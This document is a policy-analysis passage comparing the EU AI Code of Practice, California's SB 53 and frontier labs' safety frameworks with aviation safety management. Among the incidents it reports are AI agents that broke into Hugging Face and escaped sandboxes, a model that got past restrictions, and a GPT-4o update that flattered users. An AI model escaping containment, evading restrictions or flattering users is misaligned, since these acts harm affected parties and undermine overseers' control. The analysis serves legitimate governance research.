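The Code requires a company to review its own methods in a yearly framework assessment. Part 5 sets no such deadline, so an airline with a weak accountable executive can let its assessments go out of date. The Code's assessment must also look 12 months ahead, which suits a technology that changes much faster than aircraft do.

However, the Code's risk cycle centres on a model, whereas an SMS covers the organisation, including parts that have little to do with any particular aircraft. An airline would have to examine an agreement like the one between Anthropic and the contractor that set up its test machines. A signatory to the Code might examine such an agreement under its duty to isolate models securely or to study incidents, but the Code contains no general duty to analyse how the company works with others.

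Models that a company uses only internally are a further problem. Papadatos argues that they remain outside the Code, because the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market. The Code's text is less clear-cut. The framework must take account of models the company is developing or using, and a Model Report must describe any use of the model in building or testing other models. These passages cover a model before it goes to market and its use inside the company afterwards. They are much harder to apply to a research model that will never be placed on the market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running on such a model.

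The Code's limit to systemic risks matters just as much. Further training had changed GPT-4o's behaviour in the update that flattered users, which is a listed example of a material change, and the Code includes public mental health among the things a systemic risk might affect. The Code would also have required open-ended testing, in which staff might again have sensed that something was wrong. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can flatter people. OpenAI could have replied that the number of users made the harm large, or that the harm was not systemic at all, and the Code would have supported either answer reasonably well. An airline does not have to settle this kind of question before it deals with a hazard.

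Companies also choose their own trigger points and monitoring methods. This is sensible up to a point, since a firm with one model and a firm with 20 need different schedules, but it makes their work hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that existing requirements leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Companies use different methods and baselines, and their evaluations cover special arrangements less consistently, such as trusted access, which gives selected users fuller use of a model. GovAI adds that outsiders can see little of how companies pass on and respond to worrying findings, the part of the process that failed in Washington.

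Much of the Code's flexibility comes from the word "appropriate", which it applies to trigger points, monitoring, safeguards, resources and much else. The glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through accepted best practice or something more advanced. This is stricter than everyday usage, because convenience alone does not make a method appropriate. The company still decides what is necessary, though the AI Office can disagree.

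Part 5 also uses the word "appropriate" in its basic requirement, which is that an SMS be appropriate to the organisation's size, scope and complexity. But an airline can only adjust the scale of its eight sources of information and cannot drop any of them, while a signatory can choose among methods. An airline's SMS also relies on technical rules. Papadatos gives the example of the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures, fewer than one in a billion flight hours, and wants future AI regulation to set explicit limits too. That limit comes from aircraft design standards, not from Part 5. AI developers have to write both their equivalent of the design standard and the procedure for checking it.

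The regulators also get involved at different stages. Aircraft manufacturers must submit their SMS plans to the FAA for approval. The AI Office receives each framework and Model Report, but the Code doesn't require its consent before a release, and each company confirms its own framework. The Office exerts its influence afterwards, through questions and enforcement. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, some about monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

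The exemption for similarly safe models removes some of the checks that make the Code resemble an SMS. A company compares a new model with a reference model whose risks it has no reason to consider unacceptable. The reference must have been through the full process or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, so some reference models may never have had an assessment of this kind. The new model qualifies for a given risk under three conditions:

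- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor differences;
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates and need not publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still monitor the model, track incidents and report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped.

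The exemption is reasonable because companies release many small variants of the same model, and putting each through the whole procedure would take scarce skilled evaluators away from models that might be dangerous. But the comparison works better for abilities, which benchmarks measure, than for behaviour. An update like the one to GPT-4o could make a model treat vulnerable users much worse without raising its score on any benchmark of dangerous skills. The rule about other known differences would help only if the company already knew of the problem. In aviation, revising an existing system is reason enough to apply safety risk management, even if engineers expect the new version to be as safe as the old one.

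Together, the measures give a signatory something close to safety risk management for each of its models, and much of safety assurance. They cover the organisation around the models, and staff training and communication, in much less detail. This is closer to a manufacturer's duty to monitor one aircraft type than to a full SMS. A company that wanted the rest of an SMS could add a confidential reporting system and extend its reviews to contractors and internal research models without breaking the Code's rules.

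The Code also needs revision as the technology changes. When the chairs finished their work, they asked the Commission for regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. They had written the chapter assuming that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that unless the Commission adjusts the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute, it may soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates of several hundred within a few years. The AI Office would then have to read Model Reports for many models that pose little of the risk the Code was written to address.

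## Whether company frameworks now work as a cycle

A company runs a cycle if it regularly assesses its models even when none has crossed a threshold, updates its list of risks based on what monitoring reveals, covers models that only its own staff use, and reviews the framework itself on a schedule. The largest developers now do most of this in some form, but often because the Code or a state law requires it.

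### What Californian law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

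The fine gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company's Frontier Compliance Framework serves SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the compliance framework covered cyberattacks when Anthropic published it in December 2025. Two months later, Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from the voluntary policy. Anyone who read only that better-known policy would therefore underestimate what Anthropic has committed to assess.

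### Six companies compared

In the table, "Code" and "SB 53" mark duties that apply to a company regardless of its own policy. The entries assume that every company except Mistral AI is large enough for SB 53's strictest duties. xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*.

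| Company | Framework and date | Assessment without a threshold | Monitoring changes the list of risks | Internal use | Scheduled review of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months; Code | Partly, because each report explains the choice of risks; Code | Internal models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones; SB 53 | SB 53 and Code; its own policy adds a yearly outside check of compliance |
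| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced in August 2026 | Mostly after particular events; Code | Incident reports, under a separate framework; Code | Agents that substantially advance its models' abilities; SB 53 | SB 53 and Code |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025; newer edition in 2026 | Code | The company says it keeps considering new areas; Code | Large-scale use of models at its automated-research levels; SB 53 | SB 53 and Code |
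| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | Code | Code | SB 53 | SB 53 and Code |
| Mistral AI | Signed the Code in 2025 | Code | Code | Partly, under the Code | Code |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, 14 July 2025 | No duty under the Code | No duty under the Code | SB 53 | SB 53 |

The 2025 dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance*, a comparison made in November 2025. xAI and Meta may have revised their frameworks since then.

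Regular assessment is the most common of the four features. Nine of the 12 company policies in METR's 2025 catalogue, which Anterola and colleagues cite, set how often the company would evaluate its models. The weakest feature is the link from monitoring back to the list of risks. Anthropic, for example, says it regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers according to how people use its models. It also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. These are feedback loops, but they mainly change the company's controls and do not oblige it to add a new danger to the short list in its scaling policy.

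Meta has the fewest outside obligations. SB 53 requires it to publish a framework and review it every year, but Meta has not agreed to the Code's trigger points, monitoring after release, or rule that findings must feed into the next assessment.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the company's promise to pause and introduced two kinds of publication, Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Risk Reports are the clearest example of a recurring assessment among the six companies.

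Under the current version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not a model has reached a threshold. Each report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that could pose significantly more risk, through misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. The second group automatically includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

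For each danger, Anthropic sets out the evidence about what its models can do and how they behave, the safeguards in place, and the risk that remains. It then explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also look back at the previous report and discuss:

- safeguards that changed or lapsed;
- decisions to start using a riskier internal model between reports;
- Roadmap goals that it changed or missed.

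An airline's safety performance assessment has a similar purpose, since both compare what an organisation said it would do with what happened.

Anthropic can set a report's cut-off date up to 30 days before publication, so just before a new report appears, the latest one may describe the company as it was seven months earlier. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it increases by a factor of about 3.4 in that time. Anthropic partly makes up for this delay by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly more risk than those it has already analysed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, still considered the delay in the August report long at the current pace of development.

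#### What the first reports showed

In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its models automating research to be very low. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material and published two versions of its review in May, one of the original text and one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes (METR 2026). Even in the second version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and it pointed to significant problems with the rigour of the argument. The conclusion may still be true, but the published reviews let outsiders see where its support was weak.

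In April, Anthropic published a separate analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which it judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for earlier models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not consider these errors a significant danger at that level of capability, but admitted that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

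Anthropic's second full report came out on 14 August, with a cut-off date of 15 July. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to low and attributed the change to cyber incidents. Anthropic also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off in contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web noted that the company had downgraded its February assessment of itself.

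A company that revises its own rating after finding failures is using safety assurance as intended. But Anthropic put the filters into service in May 2025, and they were still off for contractors when its February report appeared. The first cycle did not reveal that an entire part of the operation lacked this control. Part 5 requires airlines to audit their processes, and a simple check of where the filters were running would probably have found the gap much sooner.

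#### Who checks the reports

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, approve each report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on its models adding little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, must also approve.

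The trust can also require an outside review of a report, in public or in private. Otherwise, the policy requires one only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026, but it relied partly on what it expected from future models, so it could still argue that no existing model crosses it. Until Anthropic concludes that a particular model does, or the trust asks for a review, outside review remains voluntary, although METR has already reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports.

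Employees can also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic must investigate, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. This goes further than the Code, which only gives reporting channels as an example of good practice. It is still narrower than an airline's system, because employees can report a lapsed safeguard but may have nowhere to raise a concern the policy does not mention. Since July 2026 Anthropic has had to share the complete text of each report with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received it. The company says it made the change to protect very sensitive information.

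### Anthropic's Roadmaps

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. These goals most resemble the safety objectives an airline sets for itself. Anthropic says it will grade itself against them but does not treat them as hard commitments. Mowshowitz, a critic of version 3.0, sees flexibility as the basic principle of the design.

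Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes. The log had 12 entries between April and October 2026, and they give a mixed picture:

| Goal | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as the public does through rewards | 1 January 2027 | Met in October 2026 |
| Finish a first study of extreme security, such as isolated networks | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" without much work on physical security |
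| Review how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Report finished on 29 March, with no new goal set afterwards |
| Check training data and behaviour against Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly carried out, then retired on 19 October |

Anthropic properly tested the jailbreak goal by comparing its automated system with members of the public who had tried to get past its biological weapons filters, using eight questions and three generations of filter. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the public programme took weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it published what it counted as success.

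Most of the other goals measure completed work, such as building a prototype. Such goals show effort more than safety, because an airline could finish every project on its list while its rate of unstable approaches rose.

The retired goal illustrates the difference. Anthropic had promised regular checks of a representative sample of its training data. *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company stopped running them routinely because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and that a later repeat also found nothing. That is a sensible reason to save money on a duplicate check. However, most checks for a rare fault find nothing, so the same reasoning can lead an organisation to drop a safeguard against rare events. Anthropic's log at least lets outsiders see the decision and question it.

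### OpenAI's rules after the break-in

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which had not required safeguards for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Several of the new measures apply to all of OpenAI's research. In its technical report on the incident, the company set out plans for tighter network access, regular automated attacks on its own security, more monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. Enterprise DNA, a training company, reported in a 2026 summary that OpenAI also planned to revise the framework with help from outside organisations. OpenAI would add safeguards earlier in development and carry out an extra review when it greatly increased the computing power used for training after the main run. The extra review would be a small step towards a cycle, because the company would no longer assume that an earlier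 evaluation still held for a more heavily trained model.

The old framework also left room for disagreement about what it required. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not applied required safeguards against misalignment to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards applied only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown such autonomy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reportedly worked independently for days. A rewritten framework would need to settle such questions in advance, so that the company can't choose the most convenient interpretation of a rule later.

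Someone also has to run the process. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Spreading the work could bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, but could also leave nobody clearly responsible for noticing patterns across models.

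#### Safety cases before large training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before each large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common arguments:

- the model lacks the ability to cause the harm;
- controls would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability;
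- the model is unlikely to attempt it.

The proposal would require a developer to make its case whenever it was about to start a large run, even if no earlier model had crossed a threshold. This resembles Part 5, under which an airline must analyse a new system before using it. OpenAI's leaders returned to thresholds in December, when they proposed shared capability limits.

OpenAI had already tried something similar in August. While its largest planned run was on hold, it trained and tested smaller models to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

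This is difficult because the developer writes the safety case before the model exists. The first argument has to rest on a forecast, and OpenAI can hardly use it for cyberattack now that it has rated a model Critical. The second depends on sandboxes, which OpenAI's agents escaped again in September. The third relies on the behaviour of smaller or earlier models, which can be misleading. OpenAI's long-running model got past restrictions that earlier models had given up on, so tests of those earlier models would have produced a falsely reassuring safety case.

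A developer could reduce this problem by treating the safety case as the start of a cycle. The developer could list the results that would prove its assumptions wrong, look for them at set points during the run, and stop training if it found any. Without such checks, a safety case for a long training run would be a single judgement made when the developer knew least about the model.

### What independent scores measure

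Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria in four groups. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion:

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score with the best existing commitments |
|---|---|---|
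| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest in governance, which companies could improve by borrowing from other industries, without any breakthrough in testing models. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior risk officer was also zero. The most important result for a continuous cycle is that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because an SMS depends on that search.

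These scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. The criteria come from a framework that Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, wrote with colleagues, so a company with a different but reasonable approach could lose points. The study dates from December 2025, before Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and OpenAI announced its rewrite.

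The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades companies more broadly. Stelling and colleagues describe its AI Safety Index as covering 33 indicators in six areas, many of them outside the frameworks. For its risk management indicators, the institute compares each company's text with the Code. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), for example, uses the Code's requirement to identify risks through a structured process, and its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) uses the requirement for safeguards throughout a model's life. The sheets list frameworks for five of the eight companies compared, and none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Scoring documents has limits. Anthropic scored highest in the Stelling study while its filters were off for contractors, which readers could not have learned from its policy.

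### What caused the changes

In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic gave regulators little credit. The company named three problems with its old policy: its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest security requirements alone. On the first point, Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk, but the results were ambiguous and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The policy's changelog describes nine versions, and none of its entries mentions the Code.

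The 2026 incidents cannot have prompted version 3.0 either, since it took effect in February and the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins was in April. Even version 3.4 came out before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July.

The incident matters much more for OpenAI. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI also said that the break-in and the evidence about Astra had both made the work more urgent, and the new measures closely match the weaknesses the agents had used. A company under investigation also has reasons to present changes as already planned. The incident probably shaped what OpenAI changed, though Astra's approaching Critical rating would have required stronger safeguards anyway.

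SB 53 has had the clearest influence on company frameworks. Anthropic published its compliance plan 13 days before the law took effect. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, almost exactly the figures in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The law did not produce the Risk Reports, but it requires companies to review their frameworks every year, whereas they previously revised them whenever they chose.

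The Code's influence is harder to isolate because OpenAI and Anthropic each use one document to satisfy several sets of rules. xAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks within eight weeks of the date in August 2025 when the EU's rules began to apply, which is consistent with the Code having influenced them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter. The Code itself built on existing company frameworks. Companies may follow the Code without saying so, which makes a changelog that doesn't mention it weak evidence that it had no effect.

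Other state laws explain less about why companies changed their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Anthropic said in February that its compliance documents address the act, along with SB 53 and the Code. Anthropic did not mention Illinois's SB 315, and none of the companies' explanations link a change to it.

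European enforcement came too late to explain most of these revisions, because the Commission sent its first formal requests for information only in August 2026. These requests are not findings that a company broke the rules. But the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for the largest companies is far more than California's $1 million per violation. To answer the requests about monitoring after release well, a company would need records of what its monitoring found and what it changed as a result. Few of the published frameworks include a commitment to keep such records.
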